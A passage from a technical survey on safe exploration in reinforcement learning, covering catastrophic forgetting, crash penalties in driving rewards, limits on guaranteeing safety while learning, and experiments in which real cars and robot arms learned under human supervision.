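A car that has learned to drive well can later get worse. The actor uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves its steering on a straight road can worsen its steering on a bend. This is one possible reason for the deterioration that Duan and colleagues saw.

Sudden jumps in the reward can cause a similar decline. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied a simulated auction in which the reward jumps at a threshold. The critic ranked actions on either side of the threshold in the wrong order, which gave the actor misleading feedback, and learning deteriorated after early gains. Driving is very different from an auction, but the edge of a road is also a threshold, where a small change in steering greatly changes the outcome.

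Learning something new can also erase an old skill. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a simulated car to park in four layouts in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. The layouts differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. PPO's success at the first layout dropped sharply soon after training moved to the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, its performance on earlier layouts fell by about 0.90 on average between when it had just learned them and the end of training. A technique that protects weights important to earlier tasks reduced this loss only to 0.76 at best.

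SAC kept the first skill longer and began to lose it at around 1.25 million steps. Nolle and colleagues think the replay buffer explains this. It held a million transitions, so after a million steps new data began to replace the data from the first layout. DDPG's published buffer is the same size. In a car that takes ten actions a second, it would hold about 28 hours of driving, so data from a crash would be overwritten after about 28 more hours on the road.

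Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed why this is a particular problem for rare disasters. As a policy gets better at avoiding a disaster, the recent data contains fewer examples of it. Eventually the network no longer learns to avoid the disaster, and the policy can drift back towards it. Even on very simple problems, their deep Q-learning program kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it continued to learn. A larger buffer only delays the problem, because disasters become a tiny share of the data even if the program keeps everything.

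One remedy is a second network that predicts whether a disaster is near. It learns from a separate store of dangerous states that the program never discards, and its prediction lowers the target for the main network. With this addition, the program learned to avoid disasters indefinitely on simple problems. This helps prevent repeated crashes, but the second network needs examples of disasters before it can recognise one.

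### Rare crashes in an average

Even if DDPG learned perfectly and never forgot anything, it might still accept some crashes, because it maximises the expected return. Suppose a completed drive earns 100, a crash costs 900 and staying parked earns 0. If p is the chance of completing the drive, driving is better than staying parked whenever

100p − 900(1 − p) > 0

This holds for any p above 0.9, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one drive in ten ends in a crash.

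*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested published reward functions by comparing a car left parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail for this comparison, seven gave the car that crashed a higher score.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how high the crash rate would have to be before each reward function scored not driving above driving. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored higher at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards, but the others were for research on autonomous driving.

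The problem also occurs outside driving. Naha and Dey (2023), in *Deterministic policy gradient based optimal control with probabilistic constraints*, point out that a controller that minimises average cost does not account for rare but risky events. A budget for expected violations has the same weakness.

Raising the penalty would lower the crash rate that the algorithm tolerates. In the example above, a limit of one crash in a million drives would require a penalty of about 100 million. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that, with such a penalty, staying parked may correctly score higher than driving with the current, unsafe policy, so the car never moves and never improves. They suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. A small early penalty makes sense in a simulator, but on a real car it would mean that crashes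 are penalized least when the car drives worst.

### Why a crash penalty teaches late

A larger penalty also has no effect until the car crashes. The penalty enters the critic's target only through the reward r of a crash transition in the buffer, and the buffer contains no such transition before the first crash. Until then, a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10 million lead to exactly the same updates and the same driving.

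After a crash, the critic needs many updates to learn which earlier actions led to it, because the low value passes back one action at a time, starting from the last. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that the slowly updated copies of the networks delay this further. Meanwhile the car may approach the same ditch from another direction that the critic has not yet learned is dangerous.

Dalal and colleagues objected to penalties for this reason. Cheng and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a model of the machine, while *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) traces it to the lack of prior knowledge about the task.

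Designers can penalise near-misses, such as following another car too closely, which can teach the car about collisions before it has one. This works only because the designer already knows what tends to cause collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that only a few driving studies had penalised near-misses, and that the safety part of the reward was commonly just a penalty at the moment of collision.

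When Naha and Dey know the system's equations and the distribution of its random disturbances, they can calculate an upper limit on the probability of a risky event before it happens. Otherwise, they add a penalty each time the event occurs in the data.

### Two worlds that fit the same data

Vignola and colleagues observed that safe learning needs prior knowledge, and a simple argument shows why. Everything a car has experienced so far could fit two different worlds, one where a sharper turn on wet leaves is harmless and one where it sends the car into a wall. The algorithm has the same data in both worlds, so it chooses the sharper turn with the same probability in both. If that probability is above zero, the car may crash in the second world, so no one can guarantee its safety. If the probability is zero, the car is safe but never learns whether the turn works.

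DDPG's noise follows a normal distribution, so in principle the car has some chance of trying a steering command in any given range. Guaranteeing that the car never crashes therefore requires a reason to rule out the second world before the car tries the turn. The same argument applies to the first action, when the car has no data.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a version of this result. In its model, a learner faces T situations and in each one can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The learner knows that acting earns a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it. Every situation the learner faces is at distance T from the familiar one.

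Suppose a learner faces T situations, and a coin toss decides which of two worlds it is in. Acting always earns 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one, which is a heavy loss when T is large. A learner that never acts misses a reward of T in the good world, for an expected loss of T/2. A learner that acts even once loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world, for an expected loss of at least (LT − 1)/2. In both cases the expected loss grows at least linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per situation will shrink towards zero.

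The result depends on every situation being unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut also give an algorithm that does learn when situations come from a fixed distribution, by acting only in a trusted region around the familiar case. It relies on knowing that abstaining is always safe and that similar situations have similar outcomes. But a car at speed may have no safe way to abstain, since braking suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. Other methods Liaw and Plaut review assume that the learner knows the safety limits in advance or can ask a mentor for help.

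Knowing that similar steering commands have similar effects can rule out the possibility that a slightly different command causes a crash. Suppose a car's engineers know that changing the steering command by 0.01 moves the car at most 2 centimetres sideways over the next second. If the present command leaves 50 centimetres to spare, any command within 0.25 of it is safe for that second, including commands the car has never tried.

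*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how a learner can build on such knowledge. A rough model of the machine defines a small region that the learner can explore safely. Data from that region make the model more accurate, which enlarges the region. The process stops when new data no longer enlarge the region. Going further safely would require more assumptions about the machine.

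Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that is guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless some course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

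This theorem does not predict that a DDPG car will destroy itself, because DDPG has no such guarantee of eventual success and a car only needs to handle roads. But it does count against the hope that a sufficiently general learner could explore a dangerous world safely with no prior knowledge. Engineers usually have some prior knowledge, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that real projects can often avoid dangerous exploration by programming the machine to avoid known catastrophes. This becomes harder as machines take on more complex tasks and engineers have to anticipate more kinds of failure.

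### What a long clean record shows

Someone might reply that a proof is unnecessary if the car has driven for a long time without a crash. Such a record is evidence, but statisticians have a simple way to show how little it can establish about rare events. If each drive has an independent probability p of ending in a crash, the chance of n clean drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

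p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients, none of whom has had a particular side effect.

A thousand drives without a crash are therefore compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet making 2,000 drives a day would have six crashes a day. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* discusses a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate below that would take about 275 million miles without a death.

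In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They estimated that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already have. This objection is fair for a carefully engineered car, but much weaker for a policy that started from random weights, because developers have little earlier confidence in it.

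The same contributor says the conditions for evidence of this kind are best when nothing changes, because all of it then remains relevant. But DDPG changes the policy at every step. If each of the thousand clean drives lasted ten minutes, at ten actions a second, the program would have updated the policy six million times. Almost all of the clean record would come from earlier policies, and the latest one would have driven for only a tenth of a second.

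## Cars that learned on the road

In 2006, twelve years before Kendall and colleagues' experiment, a car learned to steer by reinforcement learning in less than 20 minutes of driving. *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007) describes the experiment, which used neither a simulator nor a model of how the car responds to steering. The car had to follow a path set by GPS coordinates in an area without obstacles.

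Riedmiller gives more detail in his lecture slides, *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*. The state consisted of six measurements, including the car's distance from the path and the current angle of the steering wheel. The program acted by changing that angle, and it minimised costs instead of maximising rewards. A step had no cost if the car was within 5 centimetres of the path and the steering wheel stayed where it was. Any other step had a cost of 0.01, unless the car strayed more than 50 centimetres from the path, which counted as a failure and had a cost of 1.

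The algorithm, neural fitted Q iteration, is an older relative of deep Q-learning. It stores the transitions and computes a target for each one:

y = c + γ min Q(s′, b)

Here c is the cost of the step, and the minimum is over the actions b available in the next state. The program trains a network on all the targets together, uses the new network to compute new targets, and repeats. Riedmiller kept the old transitions in the training set so that the network would not forget what it had learned from them.

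Four people rode in the car, and a fall-back controller was available while it learned. There was nothing to hit, so a "failure" meant only that the car was half a metre off its path. The final policy steered reasonably smoothly and without failures. A car can evidently learn from very little driving, at least when it has precise measurements and its mistakes do little harm.

### Wayve's experiment in 2018

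Kendall and colleagues, at the British company Wayve, gave their car no GPS path and no measurement of its position in the lane, so it had to steer by its camera. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, learned on 250 metres of private road, starting from random network weights.

Riedmiller's car had already learnt online when Wayve, quoted in Tech Monitor, called its own work "the first example where an autonomous car has learnt online". In their paper, Kendall and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and make the narrower claim that theirs was the first use of *deep* reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle.

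The car learned with DDPG. The safety driver started each episode, and the car then chose ten actions a second, with exploration noise added to its policy. The episode ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h or if the driver took over because the car had left its lane and could not recover. While the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane, the onboard computer made 250 updates to the networks, which took about 25 seconds. The policy therefore changed only between episodes, whereas the original DDPG updates it at every step. In test runs, the program switched off both the noise and the updates.

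Kendall and colleagues tried two versions. One learned directly from camera pixels. The other used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. The autoencoder also learned on the car, from five episodes of purely random driving.

The table compares both versions with a car that acts at random and a car that drives straight ahead at constant speed.

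| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 |
| DDPG from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| DDPG from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The learned policies were far better than driving straight, but the car drove badly while it was learning them. With raw pixels, it covered 298.8 metres in 35 training episodes, an average of about 8.5 metres, which takes about three seconds at 10 km/h. With compressed images, it covered 195.5 metres in 11 episodes, an average of about 18 metres. A car that only drove straight covered 22.7 metres per takeover.

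Kendall and colleagues report the best result they obtained with each version, which does not show how often training failed. This matters because DDPG runs can differ greatly by chance. They also tested the car on the same 250 metres of road where it had trained, so the test does not show whether it could follow lanes in general.

### What kept the car from harm

DDPG had no part in keeping the car safe. The driver could regain control by touching the brake, throttle or steering wheel, by switching off the automatic mode, or by pressing an emergency stop.

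The speed limit made the driver's job much easier. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the car travels about 4 metres in that time at 10 km/h and about 21 metres at 50 km/h. A slow car also does less damage. At 10 km/h, the Twizy has 1/64 of the kinetic energy it has at its top speed of 80 km/h.

The private road kept most traffic away, but other drivers sometimes wanted to use it, and the safety driver had to end the episode. The program had an "undo" command for these cases, which discarded the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. Without it, training would have counted each of these interruptions as a driving mistake.

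A simulator also prevented a lot of bad driving on the road. Kendall and colleagues built one that generated random country roads, and used it to choose the learning rates, the number of updates between episodes and the rule for ending an episode. In the simulator, they also found that choosing from a fixed set of actions made the driving jerky, and that the car could reliably learn to follow a lane within ten episodes. The 37 minutes of training on the real road therefore don't include the failed attempts that went into finding good settings.

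These measures limited the harm from mistakes but did not prevent them. If the safety constraint is that the car must stay in its lane, the car violated it repeatedly. A safety guarantee during learning would have ruled out those violations, but Kendall and colleagues could tolerate them on an almost empty road at 10 km/h.

### The driver as a limit on learning

Relying on a driver for safety limits how the car can explore. Kendall and colleagues describe a trade-off between the usefulness of the random noise and the driver's comfort. Larger random changes let the algorithm learn more about what the car can do, but smaller changes that fade quickly are easier for the driver to anticipate. A driver who cannot predict the car's next move will find it harder to tell a harmless wobble from the start of a crash.

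The settings that worked best in the simulator made each random push fade by 60% per step, compared with 15% in the original DDPG experiments. On the real car, Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise again so that the car moved much as it had in simulation. In the simulator, the noise halved every 250 episodes. If it shrank at the same rate on the road, it fell by only about 9% over 35 episodes, and the driver had to cope with nearly all of it until the end of training.

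The car learns about its mistakes mainly from takeovers. Kendall and colleagues note that takeovers become much rarer as the policy improves, which weakens the learning signal. In their raw-pixel training, episodes ended about 117 times per kilometre. A much better car that needed one takeover per 1,000 km and averaged 30 km/h would drive for about 33 hours between takeovers, longer than the 28 hours that DDPG's usual replay buffer covers.

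Kendall and colleagues' program sampled transitions more often when the critic's estimate for them was badly wrong. This makes better use of each takeover, but the car still has to wait for the next one. The researchers concluded that driving better than people would probably require a more effective reward.

The discount factor of 0.9 also suited an easy task, since it gives very little weight to rewards more than a few seconds ahead. A car joining a motorway has to plan much further ahead than one staying in its lane at 10 km/h.

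### Wayve's turn to recorded driving

Wayve had changed its approach by 2019. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that used imitation learning, in which a network is trained to copy human drivers. Wayve trained the network on 30 hours of recorded driving, then tested the car for 35 km on two urban routes that were not in the training data. The car followed a chosen route, controlled its own speed and steering, and dealt with traffic. This was a much harder task than following one lane on a private road.

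Imitation removes the need for random actions on the road, but Wayve's stated reasons had more to do with efficiency than danger. Time in the vehicles was scarce, and the company wanted to learn as much as possible from each hour. A takeover shows that something went wrong but not which action caused it, while a recording of a good driver provides a suitable action for every moment. At ten examples a second, 30 hours of driving provides about a million.

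Drivers spend most of their time going straight or waiting in traffic, and Wayve found that a network trained naively to copy them would drive straight ahead at the average speed. The company rebalanced the data so that turns and other manoeuvres counted for more. It also wrote that a car needs to learn both from demonstrations and from mistakes in practice.

### Learning from takeovers on a university campus

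In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. The vehicle learned from both demonstrations and mistakes. A human driver supervised it and could override it at any time with the steering wheel, the pedals or a switch. The method, H-DSAC, is based on a version of SAC whose critic predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average.

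H-DSAC learns from the driver's takeovers instead of a reward. When the driver takes over, the program records the driver's action and the action the policy would have taken. It trains the critic to give the driver's action a value of 1 and the policy's action a value of −1. These values then spread to earlier actions, much as values do in DDPG.

With H-DSAC, the driver's actions correct the policy at each step of a takeover, whereas in the 2018 experiment a takeover only ended the episode. H-DSAC can therefore learn more from each takeover, but it gets no new corrections once the driver stops intervening.

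The vehicle chose ten actions a second. For the first 10,000 steps it behaved almost randomly, and the driver took over often. Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, takeovers became less frequent and the vehicle began to drive straight, though its speed still varied noticeably. At around 50,000 steps the team introduced harder situations, with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The takeover rate rose again, but it was falling by 60,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, or about 2.2 hours of driving, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

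It then completed the training route in a test and drove on a second route, where it got around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. This is considerably stronger evidence than a successful drive along 250 metres of familiar road. But the driver temporarily had to take over more often as soon as conditions became more difficult, which shows the limits of a good record in easy conditions.

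For the real vehicle, Li and colleagues reported the takeover rate but not the number of near misses. Their simulated tests give a better idea of how much protection a supervisor provides. SAC without a supervisor had about 7,940 collisions in a million training steps, or about 7.9 per thousand. H-DSAC with a human supervisor had about 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, or 0.64 per thousand. After training, H-DSAC reached its destination in 83% of test drives, compared with 73% for SAC.

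A person who drove all 50,000 steps without the learning policy had 23 collisions. People may take less care with a simulated car than a real one, but the comparison suggests that a supervisor can remove most of the danger that learning adds, though the driving still won't be perfectly safe. Supervision also took a lot of work, with human actions making up about 30% of the H-DSAC training data in these tests.

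Other methods try to rely less on a person's quick reactions. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same group later let a ground vehicle learn while a program corrected its unsafe actions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) still relies on an expert, who takes over when the policy is heading into danger. The program first trains the policy on the recorded data, then reconstructs the dangerous situation virtually so that the policy can try different responses without risking an accident.

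### How driving companies update their policies

Wayve now trains its policies on tens of petabytes of recorded driving, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Much of it comes from the company's own drivers and its partners' delivery vans. Wayve generates artificial video of events that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. Its first customer, Nissan, plans to use the system for driver assistance in 2027.

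Microsoft, an investor in Wayve, also says that Wayve trains on data from test cars and simulation. The University of Cambridge, where Kendall did his PhD, says that Wayve tests its policies on the road and in simulation.

Wayve's driving policy initially did worse in the United States than in Britain, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks. In Japan, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), the system could drive on its first day and improved considerably after a month of collecting local data. Wayve measured all of these results itself.

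None of these accounts describes a car that changes its own policy as it drives. Wayve collects data on the road and trains on it later, though other companies may work differently.

Updating a driving policy after its release, however, remains an unsolved research problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that most studies of reinforcement learning for driving had taken place in simulation. They warn that simply training a released policy on new data may make it forget old skills, become less safe or behave unpredictably. They describe one research method that uses a driver's takeovers to adapt a released policy to that driver while protecting its basic skills. But they present continuous updating as a goal for future research that will need new kinds of tests as well as new algorithms.

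### Whether cars need to learn on the road

Premise 2 is that some machines must learn, or keep learning, while they operate. The experiments with real cars show that a car can learn this way under close supervision, but none of them shows that it had to.

Riedmiller's car already had a fall-back controller, so learning was probably not the only way to make it follow a path. Kendall and colleagues had a policy that worked in simulation, but they did not report how well it would have driven the real car without further training. They suggested that sufficiently convincing simulations might allow a policy to be transferred directly. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that policies from simulation often do worse on real roads, but they compared H-DSAC with other methods only in simulation. Policies do sometimes transfer successfully. In *MILER* (2026), a policy trained in simulation drove two full-size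 vehicles.

Wayve's experience in the United States gives more support to premise 2, because the existing policy was not good enough and local data improved it greatly. But it supports only the need for new data from the road, which the car can provide without experimenting. A person can drive while the car records, and the company can train the next policy elsewhere. The need for local data may also shrink as the training data become more varied. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, another investor, reports that Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities, with a driver supervising, without first adjusting its policy to each one.

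The time between updates also affects safety. In the 2018 experiment, a new policy was driving the car about 25 seconds after the previous episode ended, and the only way to tell if it was worse was to let it drive. A company that updates its policy every few weeks can test each version in simulation and with safety drivers before releasing it. Every car running that version then adds evidence about the same policy.

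The delay is acceptable only if the car can drive safely until the next version arrives. It may not be able to after a sudden change, such as a loss of tyre pressure or a road surface that its training data did not cover. A policy that could adapt within seconds would then have a real advantage over one that is updated weeks later. Li, Jin and colleagues argue more broadly that fixed policies will struggle to stay reliable as road conditions change. But a sudden fault is also a dangerous time to try unfamiliar actions, and none of these experiments tested whether a car could learn to handle one as it happened.

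## Robots that learned on their own hardware

A robot arm bolted to a table can learn on its own hardware more easily than a car can. It can't leave the room, it can usually stop without danger, and engineers can keep people out of its reach. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* that two such arms learned to pull a door open in about two and a half hours, without demonstrations or training in simulation.

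Each of the two arms had seven joints and took 20 actions a second. The reward rose as the hand approached the handle and as the door opened, and fell with large motor commands. Both arms sent their transitions to a shared replay buffer, which a central computer used to train a single policy. A single arm needed well over four hours to match the pair's performance. The final policy opened the door in all 20 tests, too few to rule out occasional failures.

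Gu and colleagues tried DDPG in simulation, but used a close relative called normalized advantage functions (NAF) on the real arms. NAF has no separate actor. Instead, it gives the critic a fixed shape:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

V(s) is the value of the best action, μ(s) is that action, and the matrix P(s) sets how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from μ(s). Because μ(s) gives the best action directly, no search is necessary. NAF explores by adding correlated noise to its actions, as DDPG does, and is no better at identifying dangerous actions.

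Fixed limits outside the learning algorithm protected the arms. Each joint had a maximum speed and a strict range of positions, and the hand had to stay inside an imaginary sphere. If a command would have taken the hand out of the sphere, the program changed it so that the hand slid along the surface, with a small push back towards the centre. These limits were enough when the arm touched nothing, but tasks with contact needed extra rules.

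In a separate task, where the arm had to reach a random point, the real arms did worse than the simulated ones because they moved more slowly, had tight joint limits and faced harder targets. Gu and colleagues responded by counting a reach as successful if it came within 10 cm of the target instead of 5 cm. They reported success rates and training times, but not the number of collisions.

### Learning to walk

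The four-legged robot that learned to walk with SAC in about two hours was a small machine called Minitaur. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment more fully. The robot made about 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each, for a total of 160,000 control steps. At 50 steps a second, that is 53 minutes of movement. Much of the remaining time presumably went on putting the robot back in place and restarting the system after its frequent faults.

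A walking robot with a poor policy falls over, and Haarnoja and colleagues warned that falls quickly damage the hardware. They set the motor controllers to low stiffness to make the legs compliant, smoothed the actions during the first 50 attempts, and penalised sudden accelerations and sideways tilt. A person reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of space. Haarnoja and colleagues did not report the number of falls, but *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of human interventions in a single run in the hundreds.

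Ha and colleagues removed most of that work. Their Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, and before each attempt a program chose the direction that led towards the middle of a 5 by 2 metre area. To reduce falls, they limited the robot's average tilt to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. When it fell, it stood up by itself, which took more than 12 seconds.

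The robot learned both directions in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and in the third a person had to free the robot from a corner twice. A run without human help could still include falls, because the tilt limit applied only on average. Falls were acceptable for a robot small enough to get up again.

By 2023, Kostrikov, Smith and Levine had cut the training time for walking to 20 minutes, in *Demonstrating A Walk in the Park*. Faster learning protects the robot by reducing the time it spends moving with a bad policy, but it doesn't make any particular fall less harmful. Haarnoja and colleagues named the lack of a safety layer and the dependence on manual resets as the two critical obstacles to using their method on bigger four-legged robots.

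### Learning with corrections from a person

Arms have since learned much harder tasks than opening a door, usually with a person helping. The best-known system is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. Training goes as follows:

1. A person steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that works in three dimensions, and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network trained on these examples then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
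2. The person performs the task 20 to 30 times, and the program stores these demonstrations in their own buffer.
3. The robot starts to practise, choosing ten actions a second. The learning algorithm is off-policy and closely related to SAC. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstration buffer and half from a buffer of the robot's practice.
4. The person watches, and takes over with the SpaceMouse if the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. These corrections go into both buffers.
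5. After each attempt, either a scripted movement or the person resets the scene.
6. The person intervenes less as the policy improves, and eventually not at all.

Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because such takeovers make the critic overestimate values. This probably happens because the critic's estimates for the policy include successes that the policy could not yet have achieved alone.

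The arm also has a limit on force, which works without the person. A controller running 1,000 times a second pulls the hand towards the position that the policy has chosen, much like a spring with a damper. The main part of the force is

F = k·e + d·ė

Here e is the distance between the hand and its target, ė is how fast that distance changes, k is the stiffness and d is the damping. If the policy chooses a target deep inside a solid object, e is large and the arm pushes hard. The program therefore never lets e exceed a small value Δ. This limits the force to kΔ + 2dΔf, where f is the number of controller updates per second.

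If k is 1,000 newtons per metre and Δ is 1 cm, the spring part of the force can't exceed 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Without the limit, a target 20 cm inside the table would make the arm press with 200 newtons. Lowering k would also reduce the force, but would make the arm less accurate.

The table compares some of the results with those of a policy that imitates people. For most tasks, the imitation policy learned from a similar number of demonstrations and corrections.

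| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Thread a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% |

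Each rate comes from 100 tests, so by the rule of three the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. The results are still remarkable for so little practice. Luo and colleagues also report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and that the computer booted after the robot assembled them.

The person helps the robot learn as well as protecting it. Luo and colleagues tested the same algorithm without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and it never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48% of the time with the memory card, and never with the dashboard panel. So a robot may need a person in order to learn, even where it can do no harm.

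### Fine-tuning large pretrained policies

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task, and some researchers still do this. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), an arm learns five tasks from 20 demonstrations each, plus corrections given through a SpaceMouse. But much of the work in 2026 starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several methods that fine-tune such models using human interventions.

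In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task and then froze it. A small second network, called a residual policy, learned to adjust the frozen model's actions. A person took over when the robot was about to fail in a way that it couldn't recover from.

BEE doesn't simply copy these corrections. Another network learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed action, and how much such corrections vary. The residual policy then has to satisfy

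ρ = (1/D) Σ ((aᵢ − hᵢ)/σᵢ)² ≤ ε

Here aᵢ is one of the D components of the action, hᵢ is the predicted human choice, σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections, and ε is a fixed limit. The policy must stay closer to the human choice where people's corrections vary less. When the robot learned to plug in a phone charger, corrections varied about three times as much for one joint as for another, so the same deviation counted about nine times as much in the joint with less variation.

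Each real task was limited to 90 robot episodes, including about 20 human corrections collected in advance. The table shows success in 60 tests per task and the share of online training time when a person was in control.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12% |
| Hang up a packet of snacks | 0% | 85% | 17% |
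| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 90% | 65% |

BEE trained only the final, precise part of the charger and cloth tasks, and its success rates there cover only that part. On the snack task, HIL-SERL had a success rate of 0% after the same number of episodes, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. The comparison shows how much a good starting policy reduces the practice a robot needs. It isn't a fair test of what HIL-SERL can eventually learn, since HIL-SERL had to train its policy from scratch.

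Starting from a good policy also makes early exploration gentler. For the charger, BEE used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in normalised units, and Zhao and colleagues report smooth motion from the first episodes. However, the limit on ρ compares actions with human choices and does not limit force or distance, so it is not a safety constraint. The policy also continued to break the limit in some states throughout training.

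In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) used no corrections during practice. A long task succeeds only if every step does, so a few weak steps can make an otherwise capable policy fail. If three steps each succeed half the time, the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time. Their method, PARTS, trains a residual policy for each weak step and uses the frozen model for the rest.

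A person identifies the weak steps and writes down when each one starts, what counts as success, and which movements the residual policy may change. AI coding agents turn these instructions into programs that switch on the residual policy, check the result and reset the scene where possible. In a task that involved sorting LEGO bricks, the residual policy could change only how far the gripper opened, within set limits. An untrained residual policy changes nothing, so apart from exploration noise, the robot at first behaves as it would with the pretrained model alone.

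After 17 minutes of practice, the share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. After 29 minutes, the success rate for moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. The success rate on the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their case, quadrupled. People still had to check whether the earbuds were properly seated, take them out of the case, and pick them up from the floor.

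Freezing the large model also protects skills that already work. On the cable task, Su and colleagues compared PARTS with a method that kept updating the whole model, and that method's success rate fell from 50% to 20%. It sometimes got worse at unplugging the cable, which the original policy did reliably. Each rate comes from only 20 tests, but the drop is consistent with how new updates tend to damage old skills.

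### Predicting failures before they happen

None of these methods explicitly predicts whether an action will cause damage. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds such a prediction to reduce failures that require a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that rolls out of reach.

Before online learning starts, a person records three kinds of examples by steering the robot: doing the task, recovering from near-failures, and failing. From these the program trains a task policy, a recovery policy, and a model that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. For each action that the task policy proposes, the model estimates

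C = Σ γⁱ × Pr(failure i steps from now), for i = 0 to H

H is the number of steps the model predicts, and γ gives later failures less weight. If C exceeds a threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. Only the task policy continues to learn online, because the robot has little failure data for training the other two parts.

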